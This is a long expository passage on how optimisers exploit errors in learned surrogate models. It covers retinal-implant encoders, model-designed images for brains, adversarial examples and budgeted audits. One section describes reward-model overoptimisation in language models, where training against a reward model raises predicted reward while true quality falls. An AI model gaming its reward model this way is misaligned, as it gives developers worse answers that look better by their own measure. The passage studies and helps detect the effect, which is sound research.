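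The more candidates an optimiser searches, the more likely it is to find one that the surrogate badly overrates. If the surrogate badly overrates one candidate in a thousand, a random pool of a thousand has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one, and the optimiser tends to choose an overrated candidate when the pool contains one. Ma and Zhao prove that, in the worst case, the probability of choosing one grows in proportion to the size of the pool until it approaches certainty.

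They also prove that a surrogate can be accurate on average and still rate the worst candidate highest. They measure accuracy by *R*², the share of the variation in true scores that the predictions account for, and they can construct such a surrogate for any *R*² below 1. They can also construct one with a very poor *R*² that rates the best candidate highest. These are extreme cases, but *R*² was an unreliable guide in their experiments too. Across 432 surrogates for three design tasks with known answers, the rank correlation between *R*² and the quality of the surrogate's choices was as low as 0.33 in one condition.

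*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews stronger impossibility results. One concerns a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. These functions have no false minima and are easy to minimise for anyone who knows the function. A surrogate can learn them with a small average error from a manageable number of random samples. Yet no method that uses only such samples can guarantee to find a point whose value is much closer than 0.5 to the minimum, because the samples don't reveal where the minimum is.

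Qian and colleagues also prove that, for several kinds of problem, it is enough for the surrogate to be accurate along the path the optimiser takes. An optimiser that compares values needs accurate values on that path, and gradient descent needs accurate slopes. But the path depends on the surrogate, so nobody knows where accuracy is needed until the surrogate has been fitted and the search has run.

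#### Two larger examples

In a realistic case from aircraft design, *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) had optimisers search for efficient wings described by 38 variables. A neural surrogate scored a wing in about a second, while the flow simulation it replaced took 30 processor-hours on average. The surrogate's training data contained only wings for which the simulation had worked. One optimiser searched with the surrogate alone, then sent its 32 top-rated wings to the simulator. In ten runs at the lowest of three lift settings, none of the 320 wings produced a valid result. At the other two settings, 26 and 37 per cent did.

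An invalid result means that the simulation software could not build a mesh around the wing or complete the flow calculation, so the wing's true performance is unknown and might be good. The wings with valid results were excellent, slightly better on average than those from optimisers that learned from the simulator's results. The surrogate was therefore useful, but a disproportionate share of its highest predictions were for designs that the simulator could not check. Classifiers built to predict these failures were also less reliable on the optimisers' proposals. They did moderately well on the original data, scoring 0.65 to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but their scores on the proposals ranged from 0.41 to 0.75.

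Bastani and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation of refugee resettlement, in which an algorithm assigns people to cities to increase employment. They built the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method fits a model to past placements, optimises the assignment on it, and also uses a model to estimate the benefit. It produced spurious gains of around 60 per cent. Published estimates for real programmes, which used similar methods, range from 22 to 75 per cent. Those gains may be real, but the method would have estimated gains of this size even if there were none.

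Bastani and colleagues examined 55 papers in *Management Science* that optimised decisions on a fitted model. They found that 53 also used a model to evaluate the result, and 35 of those used the same model for both.

### Right values, wrong slopes

As Brody recognised, a surrogate's slope can be wrong where its value is right. Take the same true score as before, *f*(*s*) = *s* − *s*²/4, and suppose that the surrogate is

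*f̂*(*s*) = *f*(*s*) + 0.01 sin(100*s*)

The added ripple changes the value by at most 0.01, but its slope is cos(100*s*), which varies between −1 and 1. The true slope between *s* = 0 and *s* = 2 is never more than 1, so in part of every wave the surrogate slopes downwards although the true score is rising. Each wave is about 0.06 wide and has a false peak. An optimiser that starts at *s* = 0.5 and climbs in small steps stops at about 0.527, where the true score is 0.46, although the true score reaches 1 at *s* = 2. With a loss instead of a score, the false peaks become false minima.

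Unlike the failure with the straight line, this one involves almost no surrogate gap for the optimiser to exploit. The optimiser ends with a mediocre stimulus, but the surrogate's prediction for it is correct to within 0.01. A search that compared values across the whole range would be unaffected by the ripples and finish close to *s* = 2.

In both examples, the surrogate's error changes by the sum of the slope errors along the optimiser's path. In the ripple example the slope errors are large but alternate in sign, so they cancel. In the straight-line example the surrogate's slope is too high everywhere beyond *s* = 0.5, and the errors add up to 3.06 by *s* = 4. Slope errors therefore create a large surrogate gap when they keep the same sign along the path. Ripples can still contribute indirectly, by turning the search towards a region where the surrogate's values are also wrong.

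Some researchers conclude that a surrogate for optimisation should match slopes rather than values. Adding a constant to every prediction makes all the values wrong but leaves the best stimulus unchanged. Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) use this point to motivate their method in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*. They cite a 2025 proof by Hoang and colleagues that the error in the surrogate's slopes limits how badly a gradient search can do. In a test on a function with four inputs, they found that slope errors rose considerably as the training set shrank. The same reasoning leads to surrogates trained to rank stimuli correctly, whatever values they predict.

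Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, tested both kinds of accuracy on 117 small optimisation problems. Their basic method, which estimated slopes by nudging each input of the true function, solved 67 problems to high accuracy. With a neural surrogate's slopes in place of the measured ones, it solved 65. That difference is too small to show that the surrogate's slopes were harmful, but they clearly brought no benefit. When the surrogate only suggested extra steps, and the method kept only those that improved the true function's value, it solved 84.

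Training on slopes made a much larger difference. When the surrogate was trained on measured slopes as well as values, 70 per cent of its suggested steps passed the check against the true function, compared with 15 per cent when it was trained on values alone. Berguin (2024), in *Jacobian-Enhanced Neural Networks*, recommends the same kind of training for engineering design, but notes that it helps only where slopes are easy to obtain and the true function is smooth. A living retina provides no slopes, and an engineer who could compute them from a simulator would have less need for a surrogate.

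### More settings, more room for error

Small errors matter more when the stimulus has many settings, because the optimiser can make them add up. Suppose the surrogate's slope is wrong by 0.001 for each of 675 settings, the number in the larger simulated implant. If every setting changes by one unit in a random direction, most of the errors cancel, and the total error is typically about 0.001 × √675 = 0.026. If each setting instead moves one unit in the direction where its error improves the predicted result, the errors add up to 0.001 × 675 = 0.675, which is 26 times as large.

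Random test stimuli reveal the smaller error, but optimised stimuli can approach the larger one. The ratio between them is the square root of the number of settings, or about 8 for an implant with 60 settings. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a similar explanation of adversarial images in 2014, arguing that a change too small to see in any one pixel can have a large effect when thousands of pixels change together.

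The calculation gives a worst case. An optimiser follows the surrogate's slope, which is the true slope plus the error. It moves a setting in the wrong direction only where the error is opposite in sign to the true slope and larger in size. Settings that hardly affect the true response are the most likely to move the wrong way, because even a small error can outweigh their true slope.

More settings also make the training data sparser, as Granley and colleagues suspected of their larger implant. Their 50,000 stimuli could cover every combination of high and low values for 15 settings (2¹⁵ is 32,768), but not for 450. A network doesn't need to see every combination, because it can learn regularities that hold across them, but the data are unlikely to show where those regularities fail. Bastani and colleagues conjecture that false gains grow with the number of dimensions.

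An encoder's shared weights also affect which errors it exploits. Some parts of its output, such as a default pulse frequency, are the same for every target, and training adjusts them using the slope averaged over many targets. Errors that lower the predicted loss for one target but raise it for another mostly cancel in this average. An error that lowers the predicted loss for every target doesn't cancel, so training pushes the output in its direction at every step.

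For example, suppose the surrogate wrongly predicts that weak, rapid pulses produce a small, bright dot. Any digit can be drawn with small, bright dots, so an encoder that learns to use these pulses lowers its predicted loss on all digits. This fits the implant result, but the study did not test whether one error accounted for many of the failures. The shared weights may also offer some protection, because an encoder may be unable to learn thousands of errors that each suit only one target, whereas a direct search for a single stimulus can use such an error.

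### How the true score changes as optimisation continues

In the straight-line example, the true score rose and then fell while the predicted score kept rising. The best-known measurements of this pattern come from language models. Developers often train a language model to give answers that people like. Human judgements are expensive, so developers fit a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They then use the reward model as a surrogate for human judgement and train the language model to score well on it.

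Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters so that they could get as many true scores as they needed. In the terms used for implants, the gold model is the reference model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores for those answers.

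They used two optimisers. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model's weights change step by step to raise the predicted reward. To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how much the distribution of answers differs from that of the original language model. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas described the gold score *R*:

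- Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In both formulas, the gold score rises and then falls. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

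The rising part of the curve resembles the table of shortfalls for random candidates. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d* grows roughly as the square root of log *n*, as does the highest of *n* random draws. But selection among independent errors can't explain the fall, because if the errors are normal and independent of the true scores, a higher predicted score always means a higher true score on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall, and most of β, to distribution shift: as optimisation continues, the answers become unlike those the reward model was trained on. Their example is a model that learns from its data that longer answers are better, and keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. They did not run an experiment that isolates distribution shift, so this is an interpretation of the curves.

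Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score declined more slowly. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues report one result that partly contradicts the case against held-out error, though they call the evidence weak. Reward models with the same held-out loss seemed to withstand optimisation about equally well, whether they had reached that loss by being larger or by training on more data. Held-out error may be a fair guide when comparing similar surrogates trained on similar data, even though it does not limit the error at the optimum.

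#### Later work on the curves

Later studies have mostly confirmed and extended the finding of a rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted the results of these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The true score in this study was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, so it was also a stand-in for human opinion. The result suggests that the problem persists without an explicit surrogate, because the language model can still over-learn patterns in a limited set of preferences.

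Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model optimisation as choosing among random candidates with normally distributed true scores, using *M* noisy comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*. They prove that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

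√(min(log *M*, *K*))

While *K* is smaller than log *M*, further optimisation helps, and the gain grows as √*K*, as in the earlier experiments. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, the gain is limited by the data, and further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, each trained on *M* comparisons, with *M* between 600 and 300,000. For each reward model, they used best-of-*N* sampling with up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest reward model, √(log *M*) accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3 per cent for √*M* and 57.1 per cent for *M*. Plain log *M* reached 99.0 per cent, and it did slightly better than √(log *M*) on this model when the comparisons were noisy. The benefit of more comparisons therefore clearly grows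 very slowly, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. If the square root is correct, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the achievable gain by only about 40 per cent.

The formula from 2026 levels off where the one from 2022 turns downwards because Aouad and colleagues assume an ideal reward model in their proof. Its prediction for each answer is the average true score given everything in the data. Such predictions already account for how little is known about some answers, so the answer with the highest prediction scores as well as predicted, on average. Smith and Winkler had recommended the same correction for the optimizer's curse, but it requires knowing in advance how the true scores are distributed. An ordinary trained network is not guaranteed to make this correction far from its data. The 2026 formula is therefore best read as an upper limit on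 what optimisation can achieve, and the earlier curves as a description of what happened with real networks.

The numbers do not apply directly to stimulus encoders. An implant encoder produces exactly one stimulus for each image, so its KL divergence from a continuous range of random stimuli is infinite, and an engineer would need another measure of progress, such as training steps. Even for language models, KL divergence is not comparable across optimisers, since reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement. The general shape may still apply. The implant results describe only finished encoders, so the surrogate-trained encoder may have produced better digits earlier in training.

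## Why does the true system not respond as the surrogate predicts, and when does it?

An optimiser follows the surrogate's slope, but the true system's response depends only on its own slope. A short calculation shows how much of the predicted improvement occurs in the true system.

### How much of a predicted gain is real

Let *f*(*s*) again be the true score of a stimulus, and write the surrogate as

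*f̂*(*s*) = *f*(*s*) + *e*(*s*)

where *e* is its error. Gradients add in the same way, so ∇*f̂* = ∇*f* + ∇*e*, where ∇ stands for the gradient. The optimiser takes the step η∇*f̂*, where η is a small number that sets the step's size. For a small step, the change in a function is close to the dot product of its gradient and the step, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This gives

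- predicted gain = η(|∇*f*|² + 2∇*f*·∇*e* + |∇*e*|²)
- true gain = η(|∇*f*|² + ∇*f*·∇*e*)

Now suppose that the error's gradient is perpendicular to the true gradient, so that ∇*f*·∇*e* = 0, and *r* times as long. The predicted gain becomes η|∇*f*|²(1 + *r*²) and the true gain η|∇*f*|², so

true gain / predicted gain = 1/(1 + *r*²)

Suppose a stimulus has two settings. The true score rises at a rate of 1 with the first setting and does not depend on the second. The surrogate's score rises at the same rate with the first setting, but also at a rate of 3 with the second. With a step size of η = 0.1, the optimiser raises the first setting by 0.1 and the second by 0.3. The surrogate predicts a gain of 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0, but the true gain is 0.1.

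| *r* | True gain as a share of the predicted gain | True gain as a share of the best gain for a step of that length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 71% |
| 2 | 20% | 45% |
| 3 | 10% | 32% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |

The last column compares the step with one of the same length along the true gradient. A surrogate's prediction of how much a step will help can be badly wrong even when the step's direction is useful. At *r* = 3, nine-tenths of the predicted gain is false, but the step still achieves about a third of the gain from the true-gradient step. A random step among 675 settings would typically change the score by only about 4 per cent as much as the true-gradient step, and would be as likely to lower it as to raise it.

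The assumption of a right angle has some basis, because two unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. With 675 settings, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.04 in size, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. But a surrogate's error is related to the true system. If the surrogate smooths out a steep rise, for example, the gradient of its error points against the true gradient. With *c* for the cosine of the angle between ∇*f* and ∇*e*, the real share of the predicted gain is (1 + *rc*)/(1 + 2*rc* + *r*²). For *r* = 3, this falls from 10 per cent at *c* = 0 to zero at *c* = −1/3. Below that, the step makes the true response worse.

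The ratio *r* also grows very large near the best stimulus, because the true slopes shrink towards zero there while the error's slopes generally do not. The last steps of a long search can then almost entirely exploit the surrogate's error, even if the surrogate was a good guide at the start.

In the perpendicular case, the false part of the gain is η|∇*e*|², which comes from the error alone. The error depends on which stimuli the engineer happened to sample, on the network's design and on its random starting weights. None of these is connected to the patient's retina, so we have no reason to expect the retina to respond to that part of the change.

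### Errors that networks share

An adversarial image made for one network often fools another, even if the second has a different design and learned from different examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that this happens because many adversarial changes use patterns that predict the right answer in the training data.

They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the label multiplied by the feature is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

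A classifier can depend on non-robust features without being wrong about the data. Suppose one measurement averages +1 in class A and −1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1. A second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second measurement is more reliable because its averages lie two standard deviations from zero instead of one. If the measurements vary independently, the best linear classifier weights each by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. A typical input from class A scores 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering the second measurement by 0.2 changes the score to 1 − 4 = −3, so the classifier assigns the input to class B.

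Ilyas and colleagues tested the argument on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and pick a class at random, say "cat".
2. Change the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classifies the picture as a cat. People still see a dog.
3. Label the picture "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these pictures, then test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

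If the changes reflected only quirks of the first network, the new one should have done little better than guessing, which scores 10 per cent. It scored 63.3 per cent, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training. A small part of that accuracy could come from visible features that still matched the new labels slightly. The team therefore ran a stricter version that gave every class one fixed wrong label, so that the visible features always pointed to a wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7 per cent.

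The same account explains transfer, because networks that learn the same non-robust features are vulnerable to the same changes. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, and the designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial images. But the account does not cover every case. Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that did not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them learned nothing that helped with normal photographs. Some researchers reject the interpretation altogether, as the title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) indicates.

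Even if the account is right, a pattern that predicts labels in photographs does not necessarily affect how people see them. The cat photographs in a collection may share a faint texture, but adding that texture to a picture of a dog does not make anybody see a cat. Two networks that both learned to use the texture can therefore make the same error when the true system does not.

This source of error probably matters less for implant surrogates. Their training stimuli set the electrodes mostly at random, so few settings vary together in ways that mislead the network about which one caused a response. Models fitted to brain responses to photographs are more prone to this error because faces, bodies and backgrounds tend to appear together.

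### Model-designed images in living brains

The visual neuroscience experiments mentioned earlier provide a direct test by synthesising images on a model of a brain and then showing them to that brain. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, compare this with attacking a network whose weights are secret, where the attacker trains a substitute, attacks it, and hopes the result transfers to the original.

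Early experiments of this kind were encouraging. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) fitted a model to recordings from macaques, using the features of a single network layer, then synthesised images that drove neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area (recounted in Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025, *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*). Walker and colleagues (2019) used a similar method to excite neurons in mice.

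Shinkle and Lescroart extended the test to people in a brain scanner. They passed film clips through Inception V3, an image-recognition network, and collected about 78,000 features per frame from 21 of its layers. Using two hours of clips, they fitted a linear regression to predict from these features the response of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue that the scanner measures as one unit. They then changed a plain grey image in 2,500 small steps to raise the predicted response of one brain region relative to the average of five.

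They made images for all five regions and showed them to two people. In each person, four of the five regions responded more strongly to the images made for them than to the other images. The difference was statistically significant for three regions in one person and one region in the other. Images based on the average prediction for four people also worked in four other people, with significant differences in three regions. These comparisons show that the images pushed responses in the intended direction, but not whether they worked better than ordinary photographs or how far the responses fell short of the predictions.

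#### Measuring the shortfall in monkeys

*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) compared the predicted and measured effects of altered photographs on neural activity in three macaques. On the first day, the researchers showed an animal more than 10,000 photographs and recorded the responses of about ten sites in its inferior temporal cortex, the highest stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects. Overnight, they fitted a model to these responses and used it to alter new photographs, usually 50, to shift the sites' activity in a chosen direction, for instance to raise one site's activity and leave the others unchanged. On the second day, they showed the same animal the original and altered photographs. The model was built on an adversarially trained network, which had learned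 from images altered to make its error as large as possible.

The team measured shifts in units of σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses to natural images. About 4σ separates the weakest response from the strongest. In one experiment with seven sites, the altered photographs raised the responses of three target sites by 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ on average. The first of these sites fired 54 to 294 times a second for the original photographs and averaged 514 for the altered ones.

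Most targets involved several sites at once. Over four experiments with ten such targets each, the average shift in the intended direction was 2.7σ, about 2.6 times the unintended change. The model had predicted larger shifts, averaging roughly 4σ to 10σ depending on the target. If the one-step formula applied, a true shift of 2.7σ would correspond to an *r* of about 0.7 for a prediction of 4σ and 1.6 for a prediction of 10σ. These figures are rough because the team's searches typically ran for 5,000 steps. The model was better at ranking the targets than at predicting the size of the shifts, and the targets it rated easiest to reach generally showed the largest measured shifts.

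Gaziv and colleagues give three possible reasons for the shortfall: the animals may differ from one another in ways that no single network captures, the network may be a poor model of the visual system, or the fit between the network and the recorded sites may be inaccurate. They tested the effect of the fit in a simulation that replaced the monkey with units from the network itself, so the network was exactly right and only its connection to the "recorded" units had to be learned. Even with as many images as ImageNet contains, which is more than a million, the ratio of intended to unintended change was five times lower than predicted. An imperfect fit alone is therefore enough to produce a large shortfall.

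#### Synthesised images against the best photographs

Even when a synthesised image drives a response, it may do so no better than a well-chosen photograph. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) targeted the amygdala, a region associated with emotion. They began with 65 photographs that their models predicted would have almost no effect on it. From each photograph they made one image to raise the predicted response and another to lower it, using an image generator to keep the images coherent.

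Six new people viewed these images in a scanner, along with the photographs that the models ranked highest and lowest. The images designed to raise the response did so relative to the starting photographs, but they did no better than the top-ranked photographs. The images designed to lower the response did not do so significantly (*p* = 0.088), but the lowest-ranked photographs did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search may exploit the model's errors on unfamiliar images.

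That result is a reason for caution about untested predictions. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, synthesised images for the brain's face area. The model predicted a response about four times as large to the best grey image (0.339) as to a photograph of a face (0.080), but the researchers did not show the image to anyone in a scanner. The model predicted a similar response to a colour version, and they attribute part of that response to an adversarial texture laid over the face.

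### Small changes that do affect brains and people

A surrogate's prediction of a large response to a tiny change can be correct. The altered photographs that changed the responses of the monkeys' neurons looked almost the same as the originals to the human eye. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, developed a way to attack neurons in the primate visual system and found them about as susceptible as adversarially trained networks.

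Adversarial images can also influence what people report seeing. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues described images that misled both networks and people who saw them only briefly. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo reported stronger effects on people in 2023, using changes designed on adversarially trained networks. People and networks therefore share some sensitivity to small changes. But the effect on people who see an image briefly is much weaker than the effect on an ordinary network, which may confidently misclassify a picture that people recognise easily.

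### Models that agree on photographs and disagree nearby

Models can predict brain responses equally well yet differ greatly in how their predictions change when an image changes slightly. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, built models of three visual regions from 14 networks, using scans of four people who had viewed 1,000 photographs. The models predicted responses to held-out photographs with almost equal accuracy. For each model, the researchers then searched for imperceptible image changes that would alter the predicted response as much as possible.

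In one example, such a change to a photograph of a face moved the predicted response of the face area far outside its normal range. Shuffling the change across the image removed almost all of its effect. Changes designed for one ordinary model had little effect on the others. McNeal and Ratan Murty calculated the direction in pixel space to which each model's predictions for 50 voxels were most sensitive. The cosine between different models' directions was near zero.

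The earlier calculation suggests what this might mean. Suppose two surrogates' error gradients are perpendicular to each other and to the true gradient, and each is *r* times as long as the true gradient. The cosine between the two surrogates' gradients is then 1/(1 + *r*²), which is also the fraction of each surrogate's predicted gain that is real. A cosine near zero would therefore mean that most of the predicted gain is false. The calculation applies only roughly here, because McNeal and Ratan Murty compared directions for groups of voxels instead of gradients for a single response. A high cosine would not prove that most of the gain is real, because two surrogates with the same error also have similar gradients.

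Models built on adversarially trained networks needed larger image changes to reach the same effect than models built on ordinary networks, and those changes carried over better to other models. They also made visual sense, in that images designed for the face area became either more or less face-like, while changes designed on ordinary networks left the picture looking the same.

In an earlier conference abstract, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, McNeal, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) report that adversarial training made predictions of brain responses less accurate. Connecting fewer of a network's features to each brain response improved robustness without making the predictions less accurate. This suggests that some of the fragility comes from the fitted connection to the brain, not only from the network.

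McNeal and Ratan Murty treat a model's extreme response to an invisible change as a sign that the model no longer responds as the brain does. The recordings from monkeys weaken this inference, because real neurons can also respond strongly to changes that people barely see. Nobody has tested these images on a brain, and McNeal and Ratan Murty acknowledge that how such patterns affect voxels is unknown.

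### Inputs that only the network treats as equivalent

A surrogate can also be too insensitive. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied pairs of inputs that differ physically but produce nearly the same activity at some stage of a network. They recorded the network's activity for a natural image or sound, then used gradient descent to change random noise until it produced the same activity. They call the result a model metamer. Aspects of the input that did not affect the network at that stage could stay noisy, because changing them would not have brought the activity any closer to the target.

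If a network discarded only the information that people discard, people would recognise its metamers. The team tested ten image-recognition networks, including some of the best available predictors of brain responses. They asked people to sort the networks' metamers into 16 categories. People did little better than guessing on metamers from the networks' last stages, although the networks classified them as accurately as the original images. Results were similar for two speech-recognition networks, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

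When the surrogate is flat in a direction where the true system is not, ∇*e* = −∇*f* in that direction, and the assumption of a right angle fails completely. The optimiser gets no signal to correct the stimulus in that direction, so the surrogate can predict a perfect match for an input that people cannot recognise.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but those from late stages remained harder than natural images. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this benefit. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between resistance to adversarial changes and how recognisable the metamers were was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. A surrogate can therefore lose its excessive sensitivity to small changes and still fail to respond to features that affect the true system.

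Feather and colleagues also found that people were more likely to recognise a network's metamers if other networks recognised them too. Much of the mismatch with people therefore seems specific to each network, which is consistent with the errors coming from how the individual network was fitted. Networks may still share some errors, since several could in principle recognise a metamer that looks like noise to a person.

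### What separates the successes from the failures

The most plausible difference is how much of the response has to be right. The successful brain experiments aimed to raise one response or shift a few in a chosen direction. Many images can do that, and the response still rises if only a tenth of the predicted gain is real. A metamer has to preserve everything a person needs to recognise an object, and a retinal implant has to produce the right shape across the whole image. In these tasks, a large error in one part of the response can spoil the result even if the rest is correct.

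The type of network probably matters too. The monkey experiments used an adversarially trained network, and such networks also produced the more recognisable metamers and the more transferable image changes. But Shinkle and Lescroart achieved a coarse effect without adversarial training. They limited the image in other ways, such as shifting and rotating it slightly at random during the search, which discourages patterns that work only in one exact position.

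Fitting the model to the same brain shortly before the test, as Gaziv and colleagues did, may also help. This is not essential either, because the images made by Shinkle and Lescroart and by Chen and colleagues worked in people whose responses were not used to design them.

How much each factor contributes is still unknown. The brain experiments differed in species, brain region, network, amount of data and goal, and none varied these factors one at a time. None measured the brain's own gradient, so *r* and the angle between the gradients are also unknown.

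The results may also be too favourable as a guide to implants. The networks used in the brain experiments had already learned to recognise objects in photographs, and the features they learned for that task also predict much of the visual system's activity. The surrogates in the retinal-implant studies had no such prior training and learned only from simulated stimuli.

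## How can exploitation be detected?

The most reliable way to detect exploitation is to run the optimised stimuli on the true system and compare the results with the surrogate's predictions. A few hundred runs can be enough to check a finished encoder. If an engineer can't test on the true system, they have to rely on warning signs, such as disagreement with another surrogate or distance from the training data, but these miss some failures and raise false alarms.

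### Running the optimised stimuli on the true system

The direct check needs target images held out from the encoder's training. At regular intervals during training, the engineer passes these targets through the encoder, runs the resulting stimuli on both the surrogate and the true system (or the reference model), and records both losses. The difference between the losses is the surrogate gap. Researchers have used versions of this check on speech-quality predictors and on planners that use a learned model of their surroundings.

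A training run might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Training round | Predicted loss | True loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The engineer should keep the encoder from round 20, where the true loss is lowest. Stopping at the smallest gap would mean not training at all, and stopping at the lowest predicted loss would give the worst encoder in the table. The gap still helps explain why the true loss stops falling. If the gap stays small, the encoder has probably reached the limit of what it or the implant can do, but if the gap widens, the surrogate is the problem.

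Choosing the best of many rounds brings back the optimizer's curse on a small scale. If ten rounds are equally good and each measured loss has an independent random error of 0.01, the lowest measured loss will be about 0.015 below the true loss. Testing the chosen encoder again on fresh targets and reporting that result corrects this.

A useful report gives the predicted loss, the true loss and how much the gap between them varies across targets. An average gap of 0.05 could mean that every target is slightly worse than predicted, or that one target in ten is worse by 0.5.

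The report should also include the gap for stimuli not optimised on the surrogate, because a surrogate can underestimate the loss of every stimulus. Without that comparison, the gap that Konermann and colleagues found for one patient would look like exploitation.

The gap between predicted and true scores also doesn't show how much better another choice would have been. Ma and Zhao used surrogates to tune a prediction program with 1,152 possible configurations, all of which they had already tested. One surrogate, trained only on configurations from the worse half, predicted a score of 0.43 for the configuration it selected, but the true score was 0.34. That gap was 22 per cent of the range between the worst and best scores, while the selected configuration scored 38 per cent of the range below the best.

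### Auditing with a limited budget

When true evaluations are expensive, the engineer needs to know how few will do. Ma and Zhao propose an audit that imitates the way the surrogate will be used:

1. Draw a pool of candidates at random, from the same source as in the real search.
2. Find the candidate that the surrogate rates highest.
3. Evaluate only that candidate on the true system.
4. Repeat with fresh pools.

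A surrogate's error rate on random candidates can be a badly misleading guide to exploitation. In one test, two linear surrogates built by the same recipe overrated 24.7 and 25.2 per cent of random candidates by more than a set tolerance. But when each was used to select the top-rated candidate from pools of 1,000, one never overrated the selected candidate by that much and the other always did. Only the latter had such errors among its top-rated candidates, a difference that the error rates on random candidates did not reveal.

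Random testing also requires many more evaluations. Suppose an engineer wants 95 per cent confidence that the surrogate badly overrates its choice in at most 1 per cent of pools. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* rounds of the audit would be less than 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. With pools of 100, getting the same assurance from random candidates would mean showing that at most about one candidate in 10,000 is badly overrated, which takes about 30,000 evaluations without a failure.

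The cost depends heavily on what the audit has to establish. All the figures below are for 95 per cent confidence:

| Guarantee | True evaluations |
|---|---|
| At most 20% of future choices fall below a stated value | 120 |
| At most 1% of future choices are overrated by more than a tolerance | About 300 |
| In at most 10% of pools of 100, the choice falls short of the pool's best by more than a tolerance | At least 5,990 |

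The last guarantee requires many evaluations because the surrogate might underrate a rare, excellent candidate, which evaluating only the top-rated candidates would never reveal. Each round of that audit therefore also evaluates a random candidate to see whether it beats the surrogate's choice. Ma and Zhao prove that no other audit could give this guarantee with far fewer evaluations. Their version is stricter than it needs to be, since even a perfect surrogate would have failed it on a test problem with several nearly equal peaks.

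#### A worked example

Ma and Zhao tested the least demanding guarantee on a public collection of 15,625 designs for image-recognition networks. The true accuracy of every design is known, so they could check whether the guarantee held. They trained each surrogate on 200 designs, then drew 120 pools of 100 designs and looked up the true accuracy of the design the surrogate rated highest in each pool.

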